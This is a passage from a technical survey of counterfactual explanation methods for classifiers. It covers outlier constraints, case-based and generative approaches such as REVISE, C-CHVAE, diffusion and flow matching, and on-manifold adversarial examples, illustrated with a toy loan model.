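The loan model supports Freiesleben's argument. Its features have a clear meaning, so A's counterfactual would be an explanation under Browne and Swift's account. But if people repay their loans only when income + savings is at least 2, the model is wrong to approve an applicant at (0.8, 0.4), whose total is 1.2. That point is then both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The point (1, 1) should be approved under both rules, so it is not adversarial. The criterion requires a correct answer, though, and some off-manifold inputs have none, such as a grid of random pixels that has to be labeled as a digit.

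### What an off-manifold flip reveals

The counterfactual at (0.8, 0.4) may be implausible, but the model would in fact approve such an applicant. It also reveals the model's negative weight on savings, a fault that the plausible alternative at (1, 1) hides. The alternative suggests that A should save more, even though every extra unit of savings lowers the score. If A's savings stayed at 0.5, an income of 0.83 would be enough, but the alternative sets income at 1.

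Freiesleben gives a similar reason for keeping counterfactuals as close as possible. If a more distant counterfactual changes an applicant's gender along with other features, gender may appear to have affected the decision even when it made no difference. A closer counterfactual would leave gender unchanged. Repairs that make counterfactuals more realistic but less close can therefore make an explanation less accurate about the model.

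Freiesleben separates explanations of a model from explanations of the process it represents. Developers looking for errors and applicants contesting a decision need explanations of the model, so a misclassified counterfactual may be what they want. The error can also have practical consequences. The loan model refuses an applicant with an income and savings of 0.8, but would approve the same person after they moved 0.4 from savings to an account the lender cannot see. Browne and Swift point out that people may deliberately plant adversarial inputs, even when these are unlikely to occur by chance.

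Some apparent artefacts may reflect real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because classifiers use features that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. This is one of the rival explanations that Freiesleben reviews. If they are right, a change that looks meaningless to a person may still show something that the model learned from the data.

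The defence is much weaker when the counterfactual serves as advice. The step to (0.8, 0.4) requires savings to fall while income rises, but people who earn more usually save more. If A's income and savings both rose to 0.8, the score would be −0.4 and the model would refuse the loan again. With income at 0.8, savings even slightly above 0.4 would lead to a refusal, because the closest counterfactual lies right on the boundary. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) reports experiments in which unplanned changes to a person's features often made the advice much harder to follow, and sometimes impossible.

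The risk is greater in medicine. Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation with no basis in existing cases would be useless to a physician and could be very dangerous.

### Outlier constraints

The most direct repair is to search only among inputs that an outlier detector accepts. Khouna and colleagues used an isolation forest, which consists of trees, so they could add it to their solver in much the same way as the model itself. All the counterfactuals necessarily passed, because they used the same detector to constrain the search and to check the results. The median time rose by a factor of about 2 on the Adult data and 11 on Seeds. They do not report how much farther the counterfactuals were from the original inputs.

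P2CE, by De Oliveira and colleagues, modifies an earlier exact method, MAPOCAM, which searches a grid of possible changes and skips branches that cannot contain a better answer. When P2CE finds a change that flips the prediction but produces a point its isolation forest marks as an outlier, it keeps searching, because a larger change may return to the data. It also skips any partial set of changes that the forest would reject whatever values the remaining features took.

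Checking for outliers during the search gives different results from removing them afterwards. For applicant A, MAPOCAM would return only one explanation, an outlier, so removing it would leave A with none. P2CE would keep searching and return a more distant but realistic explanation.

The comparison used a logistic regression model and 50 people per dataset, and it counted outliers with a separate, stronger detector fitted to different data. On the Adult data, the share of outliers fell from 16% to 2%, but the average distance rose by 24%, from 0.138 to 0.171, and the average time rose from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds. On the Taiwanese data, the share of outliers fell only from 8% to 6%, and the distance hardly changed. On the German data, MAPOCAM had already produced no outliers.

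The constraint mattered more with a neural network. When both methods minimized three measures of change at once, MAPOCAM's outlier rate on the Adult data was 58% and P2CE's was 11%. P2CE's rate was above zero because its own detector sometimes gave a different result from the one used for evaluation.

In one example from this test, the network predicts a low income for an unmarried person with no degree who works 30 hours a week. Two of DiCE's four answers required a 97-hour working week. Four of MAPOCAM's five answers were outliers, including two that combined a capital gain with a capital loss. All three of P2CE's answers passed the outlier check, but they all required the person to get married, so a plausible counterfactual can still be poor advice.

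An outlier detector rejects a combination of values without giving a reason. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a method that instead uses explicit relationships between features, learned from the data or supplied by an expert, and penalises changes that break them. For the lender, one such relationship would be that savings rise with income, so DANCE would penalise an increase in income alone. Bobek and colleagues tested the method on 140 datasets and report that it matched or outperformed existing methods on several criteria. Experts can inspect and correct the relationships, but DANCE can only enforce those it has learned or been given.

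### Building from real cases

A method could avoid implausible points by returning a real case from the data, but real cases usually differ from the case being explained in too many features. Keane and Smyth define a good counterfactual as one that differs from that case in at most two features. In nearly all of the 20 common datasets they examined, fewer than 1% of pairs of cases from different classes met this standard.

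Their solution is to reuse the differences found in those rare pairs. In one of their examples, an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the legal driving limit. A matching man who took an hour and a half is under it. This pair suggests that the explanation for a similar drinker should change only the duration.

To explain a new case p, the method finds the pair whose first member is most like p. It copies the one or two differing values from the second member into p and runs the model on the result. If the prediction doesn't flip, it tries values from other real cases in the second member's class, starting with the most similar.

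Keane and Smyth tested five datasets and found that only about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual among the real data, even when they treated values within 1–2% of each other as equal. Copying values from the nearest real pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual to about 40%, and trying further cases raised it to almost 94%. On average, the distance between a new counterfactual and its factual was about 1.2 times the distance in the real pairs after the first step, and about 1.1 times after the second. Because these distances are relative to real pairs, they do not show how much farther the method goes than the smallest possible change.

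*A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) extends the method to use many nearby pairs instead of one. With enough pairs, the method found a good counterfactual for more than 80% of cases on each of ten datasets, on average about twice the earlier version's coverage. The distances between cases and their counterfactuals, relative to the distances within the pairs used, were about a third of those the earlier version produced by copying values from a single pair. Using more pairs also gives more varied explanations, but the method must query the model on more candidates.

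Smyth and Keane consider the usual out-of-distribution scores irrelevant to their method because every feature value comes from a real case. But real values can form an unrealistic combination. Suppose the nearest useful pair for applicant A is two applicants with savings of 0.95, one refused with an income of 0.95 and the other approved with an income of 1.05. Both are close to the line. If A gets the higher income but keeps savings of 0.5, the result is (1.05, 0.5), which the model approves. This point is 3.9 spreads from the line, so it is even less plausible than the smallest change.

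## How generative models produce a counterfactual

Generative methods draw their candidates from a model trained on real data. In many of these models, an encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, z, called its code, and a decoder, g, turns a code back into an input. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Training a variational autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, so nearby codes usually decode to similar, realistic inputs.

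The simplest generative model for the lender can produce only points on the line savings = income. Its latent space has one coordinate, and its decoder is g(z) = (z, z). Applicant A has the code z = 0.5. Approval on the line begins at z = 1, so the closest counterfactual this model can produce is (1, 1). It changes both features and is 0.71 from A, compared with 0.32 for the smallest change that would get A approved.

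### Searching in latent space

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE, which moves the gradient search into latent space. Its objective is to

minimise ℓ(f(g(z)), y′) + λ · c(x, g(z)) over z.

The loss ℓ is large when the classifier f does not give the decoded input the wanted class y′, and c is the distance between the factual and the decoded input. Here λ weights the distance, whereas in the objective of Wachter and colleagues it weights the prediction error. REVISE encodes the factual, then follows the gradient with respect to z until the decoded input gets the wanted class. This requires f to be differentiable.

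For applicant A, the decoder always raises income and savings together, so only the sum of their weights in the score matters. That sum is positive, 3 − 1 = 2, so the search moves A up the line. With the logistic loss and Manhattan distance, the classifier's pull has fallen to 1 by the time z reaches 1, while the distance term pulls back with a strength of 2λ, so the search reaches the boundary only if λ is below 0.5. Joshi and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

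The objective has no term for the number of changed features. On credit-card default data, REVISE changed a median of nine features, and varying λ from 0.00001 to 10 did not change that number. An earlier method for linear classifiers changed two, but by large amounts. For one client, it raised the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010. For the same client, REVISE changed several features, including months overdue, which it reduced from 12 to about one.

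A decoded input can still break a rule that all real data obey. When the classifier was a neural network, REVISE gave the same client a most recent bill of 2,060 but a largest bill over the last six months of 1,549. Joshi and colleagues suggest that searching in input space with explicit constraints could prevent this contradiction.

They also used REVISE to look for bias in classifiers that predict hair colour from photographs of faces. They trained one classifier on data in which every black-haired person was male and every blond person was female, and another on more varied data. When REVISE changed the hair colour, the gender predicted by a separate classifier changed more often in counterfactuals for the first hair-colour classifier than in those for the second. Both sets of counterfactuals came from the same face generator, so the difference came from the hair-colour classifiers.

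C-CHVAE replaces the gradient with random draws. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, look for the smallest shift δ in the factual's code that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(g(z + δ)) ≠ f(x), where z is the code of x.

Features that a person cannot change, such as age, keep their original values, and the encoder and decoder take them into account. The search has five steps:

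1. Encode the factual.
2. Draw random points in a shell around its code, decode each one and query the classifier.
3. If no prediction flips, move outwards to the next shell.
4. If some flip, return the decoded input whose code is nearest to that of the factual.
5. If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, report that no counterfactual fits the data.

C-CHVAE uses the outward search from Growing Spheres, without its greedy pass. It therefore combines random search with generative modelling, and random perturbation and generative sampling differ mainly in the space they search. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the effect with three clusters of points and a classifier that approves any point whose second feature exceeds 6. For the cluster at the lower right, Growing Spheres raised only the second feature and ended in the upper right corner, where there was no data.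 Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were in dense regions.

The latent space also makes random search more efficient because it has fewer dimensions. If the decision boundary is flat, the best of 10,000 random directions in a ten-dimensional latent space reaches it at about 1.12 times the shortest possible distance, compared with 7.5 times for a 784-pixel image.

C-CHVAE measures distance between latent codes, so a user does not have to decide how far apart two occupations are. But a small change in latent space may require a large change in the applicant's features. On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were more plausible than those from other methods, but they generally required people to move further up or down the ranking on individual features.

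REVISE and C-CHVAE both need a generative model trained on suitable data. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) avoids training one for high-resolution images by searching the latent space of a large, pretrained image generator. It smooths the gradients to make the search more stable.

### Generators that answer in one pass

Latent search methods run a new search for each factual. One-pass methods do most of the computation in advance by training a network to output counterfactuals directly.

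*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* describes a generator that takes the factual x, its current prediction, the wanted prediction and, optionally, random noise. It outputs either the counterfactual x′ or a change to add to x. Its training loss has three weighted terms. The first compares the classifier's prediction for x′ with the wanted one. The second encourages sparsity by penalising the distance between x and x′, usually L1. The third penalises unrealistic outputs.

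For the third term, the paper mostly uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator alongside a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated inputs from real ones. Here the discriminator also receives the class, so x′ has to resemble real members of the target class. For images and heart traces, the paper also penalizes the generator when it cannot turn x′ back into x, which discourages changes unrelated to the class.

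The class information matters because an input can be realistic without resembling the wanted class. The comparison method, CFProto, uses typical examples of each class to guide its search. On the heart traces, it made smaller changes, and its counterfactuals flipped the prediction but still resembled traces of the original class.

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, train a generator G to output only the change, so that x′ = x + G(x). The generator tries to minimise the following value, while the discriminator D tries to maximise it:

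E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x′))] + E[log(1 − C(x′))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂².

E is the average over the data, and C is the classifier's score for the wanted class. With only the first two terms, the generator could succeed by changing nothing, because x is already realistic. The third term rewards it for moving x′ into the wanted class, and the last two limit the number and size of the changes. Outputting a change instead of a complete input also helps prevent mode collapse, a training failure in which a GAN gives nearly the same output for every input.

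The third term requires the classifier's gradient. For classifiers without one, Nemirovsky and colleagues drop this term and weight each real example by its score C(x) when they train the discriminator. They prove that, with ideal training, the distribution of generated inputs becomes proportional to

C(x) · p(x),

where p(x) is the distribution of the real data. The proof leaves out the penalties on the size of the change.

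This result does not guarantee validity, because inputs with a score of 0.4 become less common but do not disappear. Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly along the line and a logistic function turns their scores into approval probabilities. Under the formula, about 48% of the generated applicants would have an approval probability below one half, so the model would refuse them. Penalizing larger changes would alter this figure, but a user would still need to check each output against the classifier.

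A trained generator can produce counterfactuals quickly. Nemirovsky and colleagues report that CounteRGAN was between 50 and 90,000 times faster than the methods they compared it with. However, a generator trained for one classifier may be unsuitable for another. In *AVCG*, Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) address this problem by training a one-pass generator against a distribution of plausible classifiers. They report that its counterfactuals usually stay valid when the classifier changes.

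### Sampling and filtering

Another approach is to generate many realistic cases and then choose among them. Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, do this for tabular data in three steps:

1. **Model the data.** Train a series of decision trees, each of which predicts one changeable feature from the fixed features, the classifier's decision and the features already modelled.
2. **Generate rows.** Copy the factual's fixed features, set the decision to the wanted one, and follow each tree to a leaf. Draw a value at random from the training examples in that leaf, then use it as an input to the next tree. Repeat until there are K rows, 1,000 by default.
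3. **Filter them.** Query the classifier and remove any row that does not get the wanted decision. Keep the rows with the fewest changed features, then return the one closest to the factual.

In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 36-year-old woman who earns $68,000 and defaulted on a loan last year. Her age and sex stay fixed, while the trees generate combinations of salary and default history found among similar people who got loans. The final step measures closeness with the Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages the results.

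Including the decision in the first step makes the sampling efficient. On the Adult income data, ten rows were enough to find a valid counterfactual for 999 of 1,000 people. Additional rows mainly improved sparsity and closeness:

| Rows per person (K) | Average features changed | Average total change | Seconds for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 1.59 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.93 | 10.3 |
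| 1,000 | 2.70 | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.43 | 0.43 | 64.1 |
| 25,000 | 2.39 | 0.41 | 140.2 |

On the same data, REVISE changed 5.5 features on average and C-CHVAE changed 7.8. Neither selects for the number of changed features.

However, the filter can make the result less plausible. If the lender's generative model produces rows only on the line, the approved row nearest to applicant A is always close to (1, 1). A more accurate model would also reproduce the spread around the line, so some rows would be well away from it. If applicants are spread evenly along the line, the nearest of ten approved rows is typically about one spread from the line, but the nearest of 1,000 is about 2.5 spreads away. That is almost as unusual as the result of A's smallest change, which is 2.8 spreads away. With more rows, the filter is more likely to find an unusual applicant close to A.

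Redelmeier and colleagues tested realism by training a random forest to tell generated rows from real ones. Its accuracy was between 56% and 63% on four datasets, where 50% is chance, so the rows were hard to distinguish from real data. But this test used rows from before the final selection, so it does not measure how realistic the selected counterfactuals are.

*COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversarial random forest, which applies the idea behind a GAN to decision trees. Training begins with synthetic rows that ignore all relationships between features. A random forest learns to distinguish them from real rows, and its leaves divide the data into small regions. New synthetic rows are then drawn from each region, which makes them more realistic. The process repeats until the forest can no longer distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. The final forest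 can generate rows and estimate how common a given row would be, which provides a plausibility score.

To produce counterfactuals, Dandl and colleagues add the classifier's prediction to the data as a feature and generate rows that have the wanted prediction. They offer two algorithms. The first is a genetic search that uses the forest to propose changes and score their plausibility. The second builds in sparsity before sampling by choosing only a few features to change, favouring those with the most influence on this particular prediction. It then generates new values for those features and holds the rest fixed.

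The forest may not match the classifier exactly, so both algorithms query the classifier and discard invalid rows. They then return every remaining row that no other row beats on validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity all at once. The user can choose, for example, between a close counterfactual and a more plausible one.

### Diffusion and flow matching for images

Images have far more dimensions than most tables, and recent methods use generative models that change an image gradually. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. It can create an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the factual instead. Their method, DiME, first adds a moderate amount of noise:

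z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is random noise and α sets how much of the original remains. The noise hides fine details but keeps the general structure of the image. DiME then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the wanted class.

The classifier learned from clean images, so it may be unreliable on noisy ones. At each step, DiME therefore finishes cleaning a copy of the image, computes the gradient on that copy, and uses that gradient to adjust the next step on the noisy image. A second loss keeps the copy visually similar to the factual, and a small L1 term limits the pixel changes. If the classifier does not assign the final image to the wanted class, DiME increases the weight of the classifier loss and tries again, making at most three attempts.

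Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on classifiers of face photographs, including one that detects smiles. A face-recognition network matched 98% of the successful smile counterfactuals to the original person.

The repeated cleaning takes a lot of computation. DiME goes back through 60 noise levels, cleaning a copy of the image along the way. The first copy takes 59 further cleaning steps, the next takes 58, and so on, which adds up to about 1,800 runs of the diffusion network per attempt. A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in one step and is about 20 times faster. *FiRe* (2026) also predicts clean images directly, and replaces the step-by-step noise removal with repeated refinement at a fixed noise setting.

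Flow matching replaces the noisy path with a smooth one. It trains a network to give the direction and speed at which each point should move so that one distribution gradually turns into another. Training draws a start point z₀ and an end point z₁, picks a point on the straight line between them,

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁,

and teaches the network to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ there. After training, following the predicted velocities moves a new point from the first distribution to the second. Following them in reverse moves it back.

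*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the latent space of an existing image generator. Its flow connects random noise to the latent codes of the images that the classifier assigns to each class. To turn an 8 into a 6, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label 8, which removes information about the digit but keeps the handwriting style. It then runs the flow forwards with the label 6. Cao and colleagues call the backward run lifting, the forward run landing, and the two together a leap.

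A full leap may go farther than necessary. Applicant A is in the middle of the refused part of the line, which runs from 0 to 1. If applicants are spread evenly, a full leap lands in the middle of the approved part, at (1.25, 1.25), which is 1.06 from A. LeapFactual therefore takes many small leaps, each of which replaces only some of the class information, and stops once the classifier gives the wanted class. For A, it would stop shortly after (1, 1).

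The number of leaps controls a trade-off between validity and proximity. In a test that turned ordinary faces into smiling ones and vice versa, five small leaps reached the wanted class in 71% of cases and 20 leaps did so in 99%. A score of visual difference rose from 0.149 to 0.180, while random pairs of faces scored 0.555. LeapFactual uses only the class labels, not the gradient, so a person could take the classifier's place. This test used an image-and-text model in place of a person.

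An image that stops at the classifier's boundary can still fall short of the true boundary between classes. LeapFactual has an optional second stage that pushes the image further into the wanted class by using a larger step to land than to lift. Cao and colleagues tested this stage on galaxy images with a classifier that had 81.1% accuracy. Adding first-stage counterfactuals to the classifier's training data, labelled with the class they were meant to show, reduced its accuracy to 79.7%, while adding counterfactuals from both stages raised it to 82.4%. This suggests that many first-stage images had flipped the prediction without becoming good examples of the new class.

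*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the leaps and the latent space when generating a counterfactual. Its flow runs from images of one class to images of another, so it moves the factual's pixels directly towards the wanted class. To keep the changes small, training pairs each starting image with the most similar image in a random batch from the wanted class, using a separate autoencoder to measure similarity. An added classification loss steers the flow towards the wanted prediction, with more weight near the end of the path.

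CounterFlow produces a counterfactual by following the flow once, which took 40 steps in the main tests. It reached the wanted class for 99.6% of handwritten digits and all the small photographs tested. In most of the paths that Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction flips early, and the remaining steps make the image more typical of its new class. Stopping earlier would therefore often give a valid counterfactual that is closer to the original, though probably less plausible.

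The pairing appears to help CounterFlow stay near the factual. When Sevellec and colleagues used random pairs for the photographs instead, a measure of distance from the original class rose from 117 to 125. But this measure compares whole sets of images, so it does not show how much any single image changed.

### Adding sparsity to a generated counterfactual

The methods enforce validity and sparsity at different stages:

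| Method | Validity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Loss during the search, which stops at the flip | No separate term |
| C-CHVAE | Query for every candidate | None |
| Conditional generator | Training loss | L1 term in the training loss |
| CounteRGAN | Training loss, or weighted training data | L1 and L2 penalties in the training loss |
| MCCE | Wanted decision during sampling, then a filter | Filter |
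| CountARFactuals | Wanted prediction during sampling, then a filter | Choice of features to change, then a filter |
| DiME | Loss during noise removal, with up to three attempts | Small L1 term for pixels |
| LeapFactual | Query after each leap | None |
| CounterFlow | Training loss | None |

Methods without a sparsity term could remove unnecessary changes afterwards, as Growing Spheres does. *FlowCF* (2026) lists this pruning and an L1 term as the two usual ways to add sparsity to gradient-based methods. But pruning can take a counterfactual off the manifold again. If A's generated counterfactual is (1, 1), resetting savings to 0.5 gives (1, 0.5), which the model still approves. Only income now differs from A's original values, but the point is 3.5 spreads from the line. It is less plausible than the smallest change and farther from A.

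Some newer methods build sparsity into the generation. *CounterFlowNet* first chooses which features to change and then assigns their values, one decision at a time. *FlowCF* uses flow matching to move tabular data between classes in a single step, while optimising for the exact number of changed features. Neither approach could find a sparse counterfactual for A on the line, because every other point on it differs from A in both income and savings.

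## How generative counterfactuals go wrong

A generative model learns the data manifold from examples, so its version of the manifold is only approximate. Its decoder is reliable near the codes of the training data, but a search for a counterfactual can end far from all of them. The output there may be no more realistic than the result of the smallest input change that flips the classifier's decision. Even a realistic output can mislead, because the classifier may have changed its decision for a reason that no viewer would notice, or because a very different classifier might have led to the same output.

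### Latent paths that leave the data

Gradient search usually stays closer to the data in latent space than in input space, and Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, worked out why. In input space, a small step follows the gradient ∇f(x) of the classifier's score for the wanted class. In latent space, a small step changes the decoded input by approximately

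λ · J Jᵀ · ∇f(x),

where λ is the step size and J is the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each latent coordinate. If the data are thin in some direction, moving through latent space changes the decoded input very little in that direction. Multiplying by J Jᵀ then removes most of the part of the gradient that leads off the manifold.

Dombrowski and colleagues prefer a normalising flow as the generator. This network turns simple random noise into data and can run exactly in reverse, so encoding an input loses no information. They prove that, for a well-trained flow, the off-manifold part of the step shrinks towards zero as the data concentrate more tightly around the manifold.

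Suppose the lender's flow stretches one latent coordinate by 0.61 along the line savings = income and the other by 0.1 across it, matching how much applicants vary in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by J Jᵀ then scales it by about 0.37 along the line and 0.01 across it. The loan score rises twice as fast across the line as along it, but the rescaled step moves only about 0.05 units across for each unit along. Applicant A reaches the boundary at about (0.98, 0.93), a third of a spread from the line, while the smallest change ended 2.8 spreads away.

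Dombrowski and colleagues compared gradient search in input space with search in the flow's latent space, using points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 for input-space search and 0.01 for latent-space search. In a test on face photographs, the input-space results were closer to the original than the latent-space results when measured in pixels (2.8 against 19.1), but farther away when measured in latent coordinates (474 against 138).

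Flows need a lot of memory for large images because every layer has as many dimensions as the image. Autoencoders and GANs scale better, but they may not reproduce the original image accurately even before the search starts. One GAN failed to reproduce a person's arm properly, and its counterfactuals changed the backgrounds of photographs when the search was only meant to change hair colour.

A flow can also fail when the data have a gap. It is a smooth, reversible map, so it can stretch and bend a solid cloud of noise but cannot put a hole in it. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, using data on a curved surface with a hole in the middle. The flow's counterfactual paths went through the hole. Ordinary gradient search in the latent space of a variational autoencoder also strayed from the data, because neither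 the classifier nor the latent distances penalized entering empty regions.

Their repair makes those regions costly. The decoder gives each feature a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the codes of training data and grows away from them. Pegios and colleagues then measure small moves in latent space with the matrix

M(z) = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. A move counts as long if it changes the decoded input a lot or if it changes the decoder's uncertainty a lot, as happens at the edge of the data. A distance that varies with position in this way is called a Riemannian metric. Each step of the search follows M(z)⁻¹ times the usual gradient, which favours directions that are short under this metric. The search can still leave the data, but usually does so only when the alternatives are worse.

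On the Adult income data, with features scaled from 0 to 1, ordinary latent search produced valid counterfactuals that were on average 0.41 from the nearest training example after 150 steps. The Riemannian search reduced this to 0.05, while the share of successful flips fell only from 99% to 97%. Some of the difference arose because the ordinary search moved faster and continued well past the boundary. With a penalty on distance from the factual, as in REVISE, the gap narrowed, with averages of 0.14 for the ordinary search and 0.09 for the Riemannian search. On a second credit dataset, the distances without the penalty were almost equal, at 0.026 for the ordinary search and 0.024 for the Riemannian search, but the Riemannian search flipped 93% of cases, compared with 100% for the ordinary search.

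This repair depends on good estimates of the decoder's uncertainty. Pegios and colleagues, who used a five-dimensional latent space, note that existing ways to obtain these estimates work only in latent spaces with few dimensions.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that images need a different measure of change as well. Pixel distances match human perception poorly, and the internal features of an ordinary classifier can shift sharply after a change that people barely see. They measure change with the features of a robust network, one whose training makes it resistant to adversarial perturbations. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given metric, and their method looks for one in four steps:

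1. Encode the factual and a real image of the wanted class, and place a series of codes on the straight line between them.
2. Keep both ends fixed and move the codes in between to make the path as short and smooth as possible.
3. Release the far end and add a loss that keeps it in the wanted class, with a weight that grows over time.
4. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the factual and already has the wanted class. Make it the new end of the path and continue.

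In the second step, the search minimises a sum over neighbouring codes zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁ and over several layers hₖ of the robust network:

Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖².

The weight wₖ stops large layers from dominating. Because the differences are squared, one large step is penalized more than many small steps that cover the same distance. Starting from a real image of the wanted class also gives the search a realistic destination. A search that only follows the gradient from the factual has no such destination.

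Zaher and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower scores are better, to compare sets of counterfactuals with real photographs of animals. Their method scored 8.3, the Riemannian search 12.9 and REVISE 18.5. The gap was wider in a version of the score based on robust features, at 9.1, 37.8 and 50.1, but that version favors their method, which was designed around such features. REVISE produced the closest counterfactuals by Euclidean pixel distance, at 0.73 against 1.14. Training each image generator from scratch for the new method took about 140 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor.

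### Blurred and ambiguous outputs

An output can be near the data and still be hard to recognise. A variational autoencoder usually learns to minimise the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. If a code fits two slightly different positions of a pen stroke, the reconstruction with the lowest expected error is an average, with a faint stroke in both places. Stopping at the decision boundary makes the image more ambiguous, because the classifier scores the two classes equally there.

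Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, examined this problem with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. They generated counterfactuals for the 107 test images it misclassified, to show what each image would have to look like for the network to classify it correctly. They compared a gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues, a search for the nearest real image from another class, and CFProto. CFProto changes the pixels directly, but penalises images that an autoencoder cannot reproduce well and pulls the result towards a typical example of the wanted class.

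They scored the results with trust scores, which compare an image's distance from the class the network predicts with its distance from the nearest other class. A score of 1 means the two distances are equal, and higher scores are better. For reference, they also used the local outlier factor to sort ordinary test images of digits and of clothing into normal images and outliers, then scored both groups.

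| Images | Mean trust score |
|---|---|
| Test images accepted by the outlier detector | 1.319 |
| Nearest real image from another class | 1.180 |
| Gradient-based counterfactuals | 1.017 |
| Autoencoder-guided counterfactuals | 0.977 |
| Test images rejected by the outlier detector | 0.971 |

The autoencoder-guided images were often blurred, and their average score was almost the same as that of the rejected images. The gradient-based counterfactuals scored almost the same as the misclassified originals, which they closely resembled. Delaney and colleagues also repeated each prediction 100 times with random parts of the network switched off. The average probability of the predicted class was about 0.67 for the autoencoder-guided images, 0.76 for the gradient-based ones and 0.93 for the real neighbours. For a 5 that the network had misclassified as a 3, the figure for the autoencoder-guided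 image was only 0.56.

Despite these results, the blurred digits may have been less strange than the rejected images. A blurred shape between a 3 and a 5 may score close to 1 because it resembles both, while a picture of a shirt scores close to 1 because it is about equally unlike every digit. The test also used only misclassified digits, many of which were probably already ambiguous.

A sharper generator reduces blur but may add other faults. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder's reconstructions of digits were slightly fuzzy, while those from a GAN were sharper but had stray pixels. To make the class clearer, they continued each search until the classifier gave the wanted class a probability of 99%. Separate, simpler classifiers assigned the wanted class to counterfactuals generated with flows far more often than to input-space counterfactuals that had reached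 the same 99%.

The separate classifiers matter because a high probability from the original network is weak evidence that an image is clear. Delaney and colleagues found that their network often assigned a probability of about 99% to a picture of a shirt being the digit 8.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

A sharp and realistic output can still leave the true class unchanged. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) defines an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the classifier gets wrong even though the original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. An outlier check has some chance of catching ordinary adversarial examples, because they leave the manifold, but it has much less chance of catching realistic ones.

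In the loan model, the closest approved point within one spread of the line is (0.93, 0.79), which describes an ordinary applicant. But if people repay only when income + savings is at least 2, this applicant's total of 1.72 is too low and the approval is a mistake. A generator that reproduces the spread around the line could easily return this point to applicant A as a plausible counterfactual.

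To find such errors in images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. They encoded an image with the model for its class, then searched for a small change to the code that would make the classifier misclassify the decoded image. Because the model had learned only one class, its outputs should still belong to that class. They also built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, which they rotated, scaled and distorted by known amounts, so they had the exact manifold for these images instead of an approximation.

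They found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four of their datasets, although these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes altered meaningful details, such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, rather than adding what looked like random noise. A viewer who saw the collar disappear might think this explained the classification, even though the garment was still a pullover. The learned models were imperfect, so some images were not strictly on the true manifold.

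*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports a similar search with images generated by a fully known process. The errors it found in latent space were closer to the true class boundary than typical images, but farther from it than the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Many of these errors may therefore involve images that even a person might hesitate to classify.

In a test by Zaher and colleagues on animal photographs, counterfactuals often flipped the prediction without convincingly changing the class. They used robust features to score whether each counterfactual had moved to where real images of the wanted class lie, and a positive score meant that it had. REVISE flipped 98% of its predictions but averaged −0.48. The Riemannian search flipped 96% and averaged 0.03, so many of its images were between the classes. The geodesic method flipped 95% and averaged 0.74. Zaher and colleagues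 attribute many of the Riemannian search's failures to on-manifold adversarial examples. Staying near the data did not prevent these, because the search measures change in pixels, which does not separate meaningful changes from adversarial ones.

A more accurate classifier should also reduce the problem by leaving fewer on-manifold adversarial examples for a generative method to find. Stutz and colleagues argue that these examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes that a classifier makes on new data from the same distribution. They found that training on such examples improved accuracy.

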